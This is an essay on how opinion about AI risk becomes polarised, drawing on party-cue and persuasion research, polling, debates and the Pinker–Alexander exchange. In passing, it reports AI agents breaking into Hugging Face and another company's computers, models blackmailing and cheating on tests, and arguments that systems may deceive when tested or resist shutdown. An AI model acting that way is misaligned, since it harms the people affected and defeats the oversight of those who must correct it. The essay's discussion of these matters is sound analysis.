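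The students denied that any of this had happened. In the first experiment, they rated the influence of the plan's details at 5.71 out of 7 and that of party opinion at only 3.25. But they believed the cue would sway other people, especially their opponents. People in the AI debate who are sure that only the other side suffers from groupthink may be making the same mistake.

Cohen chose students for their strong partisanship, and his groups were small. The reports also quoted politicians giving reasons, which may have persuaded some readers. When he removed the quotations and told liberals only that Democrats opposed the generous plan, their support fell from 5.20 to 4.07, a large drop, but one that left them roughly neutral.

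In a broader sample, the policy itself mattered more. Adam Berinsky (2009) asked 4,019 American adults about a possible military intervention in South Korea. Changing the parties from united opposition to united support raised approval by between 12% and 22%, depending on what else people read. Changing the reasons for the war and the likely casualties moved it by between 5% and 12%. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes research by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, in which people followed party cues less when they had clear information about a policy. Urging them to think harder made no measurable difference. One would expect this if, like Cohen's students, they were already thinking about the policy but had too little information about it.

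### Whether knowledge brings agreement

Scientists often blame public disagreement on ignorance. Kahan and colleagues tested this explanation with a representative survey of 1,540 American adults. Respondents rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, answered basic science questions and solved mathematical problems. The survey also measured two sets of values. "Hierarchical individualists" respect social rank and dislike collective interference with business and private choices. "Egalitarian communitarians" want less inequality and more attention to common needs, and tend to distrust industry.

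The first group rated the risk at 3.15 on average and the second at 7.4. Overall, concern fell very slightly as scientific knowledge and mathematical skill rose, though it should have risen if ignorance were the problem. Ignorance would also predict a smaller gap between the two groups among the well informed, but the gap was larger among people who scored well. A combined measure of knowledge and skill went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The survey found the same pattern for nuclear power.

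These correlations are tiny. One of −0.12 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in people's answers. The survey shows that more knowledgeable people were no closer to agreement, but the correlations are too weak to show that studying science drives people far apart. Kahan and colleagues suggest that skilled reasoners are better at finding evidence for their group's position and explaining away the rest, but they call this interpretation provisional and say it needs to be tested with experiments.

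*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* describes an experiment in which Kahan and other colleagues showed people the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. In one version, 223 of the patients who used the cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 of those who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. The cream users did worse, since 75% of them improved, compared with 84% of the others. Many people miss this because they see the large number 223 and conclude that the cream works. People who were good with numbers were much more likely to notice it. When the same figures were presented as changes in crime in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns, answers split along political lines, and the split was no smaller among people who were good with numbers.

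This result has not held up well. Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with a large sample and a preregistered plan, and did not find that numerate people were more prone to political bias. When Lind and colleagues (2018) used figures about immigration and crime in Sweden, numerate people were less prone to this bias. It is therefore doubtful that intelligence makes partisanship worse. The more modest claim that intelligence doesn't cure partisanship has better support, though the Swedish result suggests that it sometimes helps.

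James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) question whether group loyalty is the right explanation. Suppose two voters both want the truth and both give a danger a 50% chance of being real. A panel of scientists then announces that it is real. One voter thinks the panel is nine times as likely to say so if the danger is real as if it isn't, so she moves to 90%. The other thinks the panel would say so either way, so he stays at 50%. They now disagree sharply after hearing the same evidence because they trust different sources, not because either is protecting an identity.

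A survey like Kahan's cannot easily distinguish the two explanations, because people usually trust the sources their friends trust. The difference matters because a voter who distrusts environmental scientists may listen to a general or an engineer who gives the same warning, while a voter who fears losing his friends will resist it from anyone until his friends change their minds. Both kinds of voter probably exist, but nobody has a good estimate of how many there are of each.

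### How climate change became partisan

In 1997 about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008 the scientific evidence had become stronger, yet only about four in ten Republicans said so, compared with roughly three-quarters of Democrats.

The usual explanation for Republican climate scepticism is that Republican politicians, with help from the fossil fuel industry, taught their voters to doubt the science. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republicans were also reacting against Democrats. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism since 1986, and used software to track party cues in news coverage. Scepticism, including that of Republicans, rose and fell with these cues, and the link was strongest for messages from Democrats. An experiment with 3,000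 Americans also supported their argument. The correlation over time can mislead, since Democrats may have spoken up most when other things were also increasing doubt. But if Merkley and Stecula are right, a politician who campaigns against a danger can make the other party's voters less likely to believe in it.

*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares two subjects on which many American conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Following the news is perhaps the best predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it has no influence on their rejection of evolution. If a general distrust of science explained both, following the news should affect them in much the same way. Tesler also compared different periods and countries and ran an experiment, and found that opinion about global warming depended heavily on how common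 ideological cues were, so the ideological split over it was not an inevitable result of conservative values.

A third explanation is that some people seem to reason backwards from a policy they dislike to the conclusion that there is no problem. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) call this "solution aversion". They found that 55% of Republicans accepted a forecast of rising temperatures after reading about a free-market solution, but only 22% accepted the same forecast after reading about government regulation. Safety advocates mostly propose regulation, treaties and bans, so they could meet the same reaction.

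### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

People can form hostile groups without a political party. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun working on AI safety, told an audience that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", like the rival Judean liberation fronts in the Monty Python film. Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician who says his heart is mostly on the safety side, repeats the joke in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and regrets that there is some truth in it.

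He thinks the main cause is competition for attention and money. If the total is fixed, every article about extinction takes space from one about biased hiring software. But the total may grow. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 60 of them about present harms. If warnings of extinction raise the total to 150 and the share about present harms falls to half, the number about present harms still rises to 75. Häggström cites a study by Grunewald, who looked at several measures of attention and funding after the open letters of 2023 and found that AI ethics had gained a good deal. The release of GPT-4 that spring could account for much of the gain, so the study does not show that the warnings helped. It does make it harder to argue that they did serious damage that year.

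Häggström expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but found that nearly all such demands came from the ethics camp. Safety researchers hardly ever complained about the actual work of AI ethicists. A less flattering explanation than courtesy is that a movement with rich donors and influence with company executives has little need to ask its rivals to step aside. *Views on AI aren’t binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports complaints from ethics researchers that others dismissed their concerns as "pet issues", and that some suffered professionally for raising them, often at companies that now spend heavily on safety. Safety researchers have their own complaints, for instance that critics call their concerns a fetish or a religion instead of answering them.

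The camps disagree less than their hostility suggests. Bristow and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes down to how likely AI is to escape human control. The camps also differ in their values, with one inclined to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the other to put the worst-off first. But they support many of the same policies and agree that technology companies rarely take their responsibilities seriously enough. Political scientists distinguish issue polarisation, in which groups' opinions move apart, from affective polarisation, in which groups come to dislike each other. The camps show a good deal of affective polarisation and less issue polarisation.

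Bristow and colleagues worry about "sorting", which happens when people's opinions on separate questions line up with their group. A researcher who fears both racial bias and rogue AI can explain each side to the other. As sorting increases, there are fewer researchers like her, and those who remain have more reason to keep quiet. The subject had apparently become tense by the time Bristow and colleagues wrote their paper. They thank people from both camps, and from neither, without naming anyone, and they left some references out of the bibliography because of "the sensitivity of the topic".

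Conflict between groups can lead people to quote their opponents selectively, which deepens distrust. Geoffrey Hinton once called the replacement of humans by AI a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that those harms were already occurring and needed urgent attention. According to Häggström, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres left out that qualification when they quoted him. A reader who sees only the shortened quotation would reasonably conclude that Hinton doesn't care about discrimination, and would trust the next safety advocate less.

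Häggström is less fair when he tries to explain why AI ethicists dismiss the risk of extinction. He suggests that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everybody equally. He admits that this is speculation. Like the argument from oddness that critics use against rationalists, it explains a belief by the believer's subculture, which is no better a reason to dismiss Gebru than to dismiss Eliezer Yudkowsky.

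### What labels do

Ordinary terms in this debate favor one side or another. Bristow and colleagues point out that "near-term" can make people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted, although discrimination will last a long time. "Long-term", they add, flatters people who apply it to themselves. If "safety" means only preventing extinction, it excludes the harm that biased police software does to the people it helps to arrest.

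"Doomer" is a cruder label that describes a temperament, which suggests that a person's gloom came before her reasons. It also covers people who agree on very little, from someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% and wants safety tests to someone who puts it at 99% and wants a worldwide ban. Texas Public Radio notes that other factions use it derisively for effective altruists, many of whom fund technical research and don't want to stop AI.

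For a listener who has not made up her mind, the label works much like the party endorsements in Cohen's experiments, because it tells her what sort of person holds the opinion before she has considered it. She may then hesitate to say she is worried, in case people think she has joined a group. Some safety advocates apply the label to themselves, which makes it somewhat less insulting but still marks them as a group. Labels such as "accelerationist" and "tech bro" can do the same to people who merely think a particular regulation is a bad idea. We can only guess how much effect these labels have, since the experiments on party cues used parties with millions of loyal voters, and few Americans think of themselves as belonging to any camp in the AI debate.

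### Republicans, Democrats and AI

Until recently, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. In a 2021 Pew survey, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. By 2025, the share was about half in both parties. Democrats have tended to be more worried in recent polls, but most voters in both parties see some risk to humanity.

Republicans and Democrats also hold similar views on AI policy. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. They differ more on whether they trust the country to regulate AI. Pew found in 2025 that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to do so effectively. Because Donald Trump was president at the time, those answers may reflect opinions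 of him more than opinions of AI.

The change since 2021 could be an early effect of party cues, because Trump's second administration has promoted AI. But most of the change came from Democrats, whose concern rose by 20 points to reach the same level as Republicans', which rose by five. Many Democrats may instead have become more concerned because they noticed ChatGPT or came to distrust the technology executives who supported Trump.

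Politicians disagree more openly, but mostly within their own parties. Among Republicans, the White House and the tech right disagree with the populist right, whose spokesmen include Steve Bannon and the former Fox News host Tucker Carlson. The tech right argues that China will win if America slows down. At the conference where he appeared with Bernie Sanders, Bannon mocked that argument ("Oh, we have to do this or China wins") and asked why Americans were letting the Chinese Communist Party set the pace. He wanted slower development and a national regulator.

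Sanders, an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, calls for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, but he does not speak for all Democrats. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed a strict AI safety bill that Elon Musk had supported and Nancy Pelosi had opposed. He signed a milder one a year later. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure from Trump's budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. The vote suggests that the issue is not partisan, although senators have many reasons to protect the power of states.

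There are signs that this is changing. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. Since Jacob Coxon's resignation, the Trump administration has criticised effective altruism by name, as in the Defense Department's post about "Americanism". Democrats are sending cues too, and Blue Rose Research has advised them on which AI rhetoric wins votes. If Republicans react to Democrats on AI as Merkley and Stecula think they did on climate, following that advice could help Democrats win an election but make it harder to persuade Republicans about AI risk.

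No published experiment seems to have attached party cues to a proposal about AI catastrophe the way Cohen did with welfare. Researchers could easily run one by describing a plan for compulsory safety tests, then telling some people that Trump supports it, others that Sanders does, and a third group nothing about who supports it. The closest guide is an experiment by Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019), who told Americans that Trump supported either the liberal or the conservative side of various policies. Many Republicans, especially the less informed and those who most approved of Trump, moved towards whichever side he was said to support. Trump has both dismissed the warnings about AI and responded to them, so he could plausibly lead his voters in either direction.

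### Will AI follow climate change?

The American public is not yet polarised over AI risk. Politicians and activists are divided, sometimes bitterly, but their party is a poor predictor of their position. Cohen argued that group cues work best when a policy's merits are ambiguous and the group has some connection with the issue. AI risk easily meets the first condition. It will meet the second as soon as each party takes a clear position, and opinion could then split quickly.

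Overall poll results would not reveal such a split. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the Clinton administration's 1997 campaign for a climate treaty. Opinion as a whole had hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans had moved apart. The share of Americans who expect AI to do them more harm than good was also nearly the same in March and September 2026, but Democrats could have grown more worried and Republicans less. To detect such a change, pollsters would need to ask the same question repeatedly and report the results by party.

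A widening gap would be most worrying if it were largest among people who follow politics closely, as it was for climate change, because they hear the most cues. Another bad sign would be a split over facts as well as policy. Republicans and Democrats can disagree about a treaty for ordinary political reasons, but their party should not determine whether they believe an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. It would also be a bad sign if journalists began to quote politicians where they now quote researchers, or if Republicans who favour regulation and Democrats who oppose it started to lose primaries because of those positions.

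AI differs from climate change in ways that may slow this down. The heads of several AI companies have more or less said that their product might end civilisation, whereas oil companies told the public nothing of the kind. It is also harder to predict people's views on AI from the values that divided Americans over climate. On Kahan's account, people who distrust industry should welcome evidence that an industry is dangerous. But many in the ethics camp, who distrust the AI companies, reject talk of extinction because they think it makes those companies look powerful. On the right, people who would normally defend business against regulators may feel little loyalty to Californian technology firms.

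In Britain, AI safety has so far not been tied to either main party. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023 and set up a state institute to test the most powerful systems. The next government, under Labour, kept the institute but changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". By December 2025, more than 100 members of both Houses of Parliament, from several parties, had backed a call by the campaign group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI. These are politicians' positions, and voters could still divide by party, but voters have not had to choose between their party and a belief that AI is dangerous.

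## What argument and debate achieve

In experiments that measure the effect of arguments directly, people who read a good argument usually move a little towards it, even if they started out opposed. They seldom move far enough to change sides, and the best-informed people in the AI debate seem to move least. These results are still less discouraging than Geoffrey Cohen's study, in which students followed their party even on a policy they had read about carefully, which might suggest that reasons hardly matter.

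### How far reasons move people

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that new information tends to move people on opposite sides of a political issue in the same direction by similar amounts. He draws on many experiments in which some people received new information about a political subject and others did not. Suppose supporters of a law rate it 5.5 out of 7 on average and opponents rate it 2.5. After an argument for the law, the averages might be 5.7 and 2.7. The argument has moved both groups, but anyone who looks only at the gap between them will think it failed, because the gap is the same as before.

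In a 2018 study, Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly assigned people to read newspaper opinion articles. Readers moved about half a point towards the author's view on a seven-point scale, and the change lasted at least a month. Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts. The articles also persuaded a separate sample of elites, though slightly less.

Safety advocates and sceptics can argue without much fear of hardening each other's views. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that strengthened belief in the false claim. The common belief in this "backfire effect" owes much to a 2010 experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe the claim.

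People can accept a fact without accepting the conclusion an advocate wants to draw from it. When Nyhan, Reifler, Wood and Porter corrected false claims by Donald Trump, his supporters came to hold more accurate beliefs but liked him as much as before. Similarly, a sceptic could accept every detail of the Hugging Face break-in and still think extinction far-fetched.

Chatbots have helped researchers study which kinds of argument work best, because they can hold thousands of conversations under different instructions. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Tailoring the conversation to the individual made little difference. Telling the model to fill its case with facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Across the versions tested, the density of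 factual claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) found that models discussing election candidates were much less persuasive when told not to use facts.

The changes that made Hackenburg's models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Few participants could check a stream of statistics while they chatted. They may have weighed each claim as a reason, or they may have taken the number of claims as a sign that the chatbot knew its subject, which is a cue in the two-route model of persuasion. An experiment could test which explanation is right by giving some people strong facts and others the same number of weak ones, as Petty and colleagues did with arguments for a compulsory exam.

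It is also hard to supply facts about an AI takeover, because there hasn't been one. Advocates can describe how current systems behave, but they need an argument to connect that behavior to extinction.

### Two audiences

Before the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, 67% of the audience agreed that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and afterwards 64% did. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who argued against the motion, won because the organisers award victory to the side that gains votes.

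We can learn little from a net change of three points, which could mean that three people in a hundred changed their minds, or that many did and mostly cancelled each other out. The scoring also favours whichever side starts with fewer votes, because the larger side has more people to lose. If one person in ten on each side had switched at random, support would have fallen from 67% to 63.6%, which is close to the actual drop.

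The vote also does not show which argument people accepted, since LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons. The LessWrong essay *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* describes a later interview in which Mitchell acknowledged that existential risk was possible but said that other problems mattered more. A yes-or-no vote groups her with people who consider the idea absurd.

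An event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 used more detailed questions. Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its central argument is that training an AI to behave well does not determine what it wants. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants came to love ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI companies will similarly produce systems whose preferences match their makers' wishes only during training. They expect that such a system, once more powerful than people, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else, and that engineers would have no second try.

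*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the event's audience. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

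The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, using the midpoint of each range, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers when they are sorted from lowest to highest, so it can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle raise their estimates. The table shows whose estimates changed, leaving out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

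| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, as one would expect if people were responding to arguments they hadn't met before. Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts may have been better able to appreciate Kestin's counterarguments, such as that language models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier designs would. But only two experts changed their views, which could easily be chance. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who had just learned a lot may have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have beforehand.

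Before Soares gave his lecture, which had "Everyone Dies" in its title, 93% of the audience already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey agreed with the same statement. Because the audience was not typical, the result is weak evidence of how a less interested one would respond.

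There was also no control group. Some people might have given a different answer an hour later without hearing anything, and others might have raised their estimates because they knew what the speaker hoped to see, although the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares calculate that the pattern of changes is 3,734 times more likely under the hypothesis that best fits it than if people were equally likely to move up or down. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the changes could still have come from social pressure rather than the arguments. Drawing lots for seats and surveying the people who missed out would have provided a control group. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, though the report openly acknowledges most of these weaknesses.

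Soares did better with his audience than Bengio and Tegmark had in Toronto. He faced a moderator who raised objections, while they faced two opponents trying to win. Chong and Druckman's work on competing frames would predict such a difference, but the audiences and questions differed too much for a proper comparison.

### The charge that nothing could refute it

Some critics think the book should not have persuaded anyone, because its argument is impossible to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that it relies on parables and a long story about a fictional AI called Sable instead of evidence. They have a stake in the debate, because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and say their own critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

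Barnett and colleagues' main objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is that it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. Millions of people use AI every day, and it rarely does anything that looks like plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system trained to seem friendly will seem friendly whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a coworker who brings in home-made cookies. She could be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence nobody should think so.

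They also attack the analogy with evolution. Natural selection works on the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and none of what a person learns in her lifetime, but training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They think training is more like raising a child in a culture where everyone considers it wrong to lend money at interest. Such a child will very probably agree. This is a good criticism, although upbringing can also have unexpected results.

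Commenters on the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum defended the book's method. One argued that a deceptive strategy may appear only in very capable systems, so its absence today proves little, and that a logical argument about a future technology can be sound before there is any data. Another thought it didn't matter whether AI is "alien", because a human with superhuman powers and selfish aims would be dangerous too.

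The commenters are right that an argument can count as evidence, but that doesn't fully answer the charge. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list misbehaviour by existing models, such as blackmail in a test and cheating on programming tasks, as support for their theory. If misbehaviour makes the theory more likely, good behaviour must make it at least slightly less likely. Suppose a safe system would pass every safety test and a dangerous one would pass 95% of them. A single failure would prove that a system is dangerous, while a single pass would be only very weak evidence that it is safe, so it is reasonable to focus more on failures. But the safe system would be about 170 times as likely as the dangerous one to pass a hundred independent tests in a row.

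Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the test passes are not independent, because a clever system might recognise tests and behave well in all of them. Researchers can check this part of the theory today, even if they cannot check its conclusion, by studying whether models notice they are being tested and act differently when they do.

The "one try" argument is a bigger problem for Barnett and colleagues than they admit. They say that AI will pass through many intermediate stages and that engineers can correct faults along the way. Their example of an intermediate stage is Microsoft, which is neither easy to switch off nor able to conquer the world. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects AI to become all-powerful overnight. But even if progress is gradual, methods that work on systems too weak to win a fight may still fail on stronger ones.

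The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of a different evasion, retreating from the prediction that AI will develop malign intentions to insisting that it doesn't matter whether AI has intentions at all. They say that whether a chess program "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary." They have a point about chess, since the program will beat most people whatever we call its aims. But the essay argues that whether an AI really wants things affects what it will do next, and a chess program can only play chess.

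Sceptics can make their views untestable too. In Liron Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the commentator Prakash Narayanan says the chance of doom by 2050 is "literally zero". When Shapira asks whether an incident far more shocking than the Hugging Face break-in could change his mind, Narayanan says he already expects much crazier things to happen and still rules out the death of all humans. No evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero, because updating on evidence multiplies the starting probability, and zero multiplied by anything is zero.

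### Forecasters who argued for weeks

The best attempt to find out what would change people's minds is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. They ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The eleven participants who were worried about AI were specialists in AI or its risks, and most of the eleven sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The two groups spent weeks in 2023 reading, discussing and forecasting.

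The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that the participants had misunderstood each other or failed to engage. The two groups mostly agreed about what would happen by 2030. They disagreed about the longer run, including how soon AI would surpass people and how well societies would adapt, and about which side had the burden of proof. The sceptics thought that a claim as extreme as human extinction needed very strong evidence, and that change usually comes more slowly than enthusiasts expect. The worried group thought that building something more capable than humanity was dangerous unless somebody could show otherwise.

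The participants also looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their estimates. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point on average. If two people disagree mostly about what will happen decades from now, events in the next few years can't settle much, which is also why so many sceptics find the doom argument untestable.

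However, the gap is easier to close than it looks. In the earlier example of researchers who sound the alarm, each independent warning tripled the odds that the danger was real. Five pieces of evidence of that strength would take a sceptic from 0.12% to about 23%. The sceptics also gave a much higher estimate than they had for 2100 when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or widespread misery. Their median was then 30%, compared with 40% for the worried group.

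The project had only 22 participants, whom the researchers had picked because they disagreed, so its results don't show how other people would respond to weeks of argument. Asking the same people again would be interesting now that AI agents have broken into another company's computers.

### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued about AI for years with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*. Pinker has doubted predictions of AI catastrophe in print since 2018. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson (2022) recalls an email discussion in which Pinker's side was more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, an early language model, while Alexander and Aaronson were more impressed by what it could do.

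On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. The stakes were $5,000 against $1,000, according to Shapira in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and set out his arguments in writing instead. Alexander replied with his own open letter.

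Pinker first argues that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing AI. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, however clever it is. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, a 2023 exchange with Pinker, Hanania suggested that people may make this mistake because they are used to defending IQ research against silly objections, and so too readily assume that one scale covers every species and machines as well.

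Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that a few more generations of improvement will make AI more intelligent than people. He cites evidence that mental abilities go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call g, and researchers have found something similar in rats and across species. One study found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in language models' benchmark scores. He also borrows a joke from a 2017 paper, which "proved" that no machine could be larger than a human because size has many dimensions (a snake is long but not tall), even though a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person.

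The two men directly answer each other on whether we can sensibly call one system more intelligent than another, and Alexander has the stronger argument. His statistics are weaker evidence than he suggests, though. Among children aged five to fifteen, a single factor, age, would explain much of the variation in reading, arithmetic and running speed, because all three improve as children grow up. Language models likewise differ largely in how much data and computing power went into training them. The 80% figure could therefore reflect many separate abilities that all benefit from more training.

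Alexander can accept this, because his conclusion doesn't depend on intelligence being one thing. If companies keep adding whatever improves every ability, AI will eventually exceed people even at the tasks it does worst. He concedes that progress must level off at some point but sees no reason it should do so just below human level. Pinker could reply that nobody has shown it will continue past that level either, and the correlations can't show whether it will, because they describe only existing systems.

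These arguments don't refute Pinker's point about observation and experiment. Even a brilliant chemist has to wait for a reaction to finish, and a drug trial takes months no matter who designs it. People will have more time to notice and respond if much of the knowledge an AI would need to overpower humanity can come only from slow experiments, but they may not if most of it is already in the scientific literature. Pinker weakens his case by talking about omniscience, because a dangerous AI would only need to know enough to outwit the people trying to stop it.

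The two sides also tend to talk past each other about motives. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Pinker argues in his letter that doom scenarios rest on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. Many safety advocates would agree that the two are different. Their argument, called instrumental convergence, is that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Stuart Russell often says that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. This argument doesn't assume that the robot enjoys power. To rebut it, Pinker would have to show that engineers can give a capable system goals without also giving it those reasons.

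IT之家 reports that Pinker admitted underestimating how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. Alexander had quoted similar arguments to him in 2022 without much success. Pinker seems to have changed his mind because of the models themselves. His letter still called most doom scenarios exaggerated, but he said he took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wanted careful safety engineering with independent oversight and legal liability.

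Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and want regulation but not a ban, as Robbins (2026) observes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice. They still disagree about the probability of extinction. In his November rejoinder, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) points out that Alexander has put it at one in five and elsewhere at one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker's description of such estimates as "moods with decimal points". Pinker is right that they are not precise, but "between a fifth and a third" is a much stronger claim than "possible", and it gives critics something definite to disagree with.

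Much of the correspondence between Alexander and Pinker is about whether Pinker had insulted people who fear AI. Alexander had accused him of spreading the idea that they fear it because they are male, paranoid or live unconventionally. Pinker apologised for any offence and said he had never called Alexander names. He stood by the word "preposterous" for most doom scenarios, and insisted that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

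His earlier writing doesn't always respect that distinction. In a 2023 passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he made a serious argument that long chains of assumptions multiply our ignorance, but he also called such reasoning the "occupational hazard" of a community that "distinguishes itself by raw brainpower". A member of that community could reasonably take the remark personally, even without being named.

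Alexander was more open about his feelings. He wrote that he had proposed the debate because it is illegal in California to challenge someone to a duel, not because he was seeking truth. He wanted to read Pinker's words to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. He was partly joking, and he did answer Pinker's arguments at length, but humiliating Pinker would not have taught an audience anything about AI. Pinker then used "Really? Really?" as the first heading of his rejoinder, above a passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. The passage sounds outlandish out of context, as Pinker must have known. Neither quoting it nor Alexander's imagined performance is an argument.

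Pinker had a better idea in his first letter, where he asked whether bets should be about "verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion". He and Alexander could bet, for example, on whether an AI system will, by a certain date, make a particular discovery that requires new laboratory work, with people only carrying out its instructions. The result would show how much the need for experiments slows AI down, though it would not settle whether AI will kill everyone.

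## How advocates and critics should argue

Pinker's bet would be a fair way to test a disagreement, but few people would hear about it. People who argue about AI in public often have to choose between what persuades and what is honest and fair to their listeners and opponents. They can't settle that choice with evidence about persuasion, because an invented story about a killer chatbot would be a lie even if it got a good law passed.

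### Saying that everyone may die

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) gives three reasons for saying bluntly that such systems will kill everyone. First, plenty of other groups already take a diplomatic approach, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but soften the message in public. Second, audiences are tired of political theatre and notice manipulation. Third, officials will not pass drastic laws unless they understand the danger.

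MIRI offers no test of its claim about audiences, and in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about extinction came last and those about jobs and children did best. MIRI's point about laws is harder to answer, because a campaign that wins support by talking about one danger may get a law that deals only with that danger. A voter who fears for her job, for example, may support retraining or a tax on automation, but neither would stop anyone from training a dangerous system.

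An advocate can honestly lead with nearer harms, because people routinely choose which of their true reasons to give different audiences. If she worries about both unemployment and extinction, she can talk to a trade union about jobs. But she misleads the union if she seeks its support for a bill mainly because she wants to prevent superintelligence, and lets members believe that jobs are her main concern. She can check by asking whether the members would see her request differently if they knew her main reason, and whether she would tell them if they asked.

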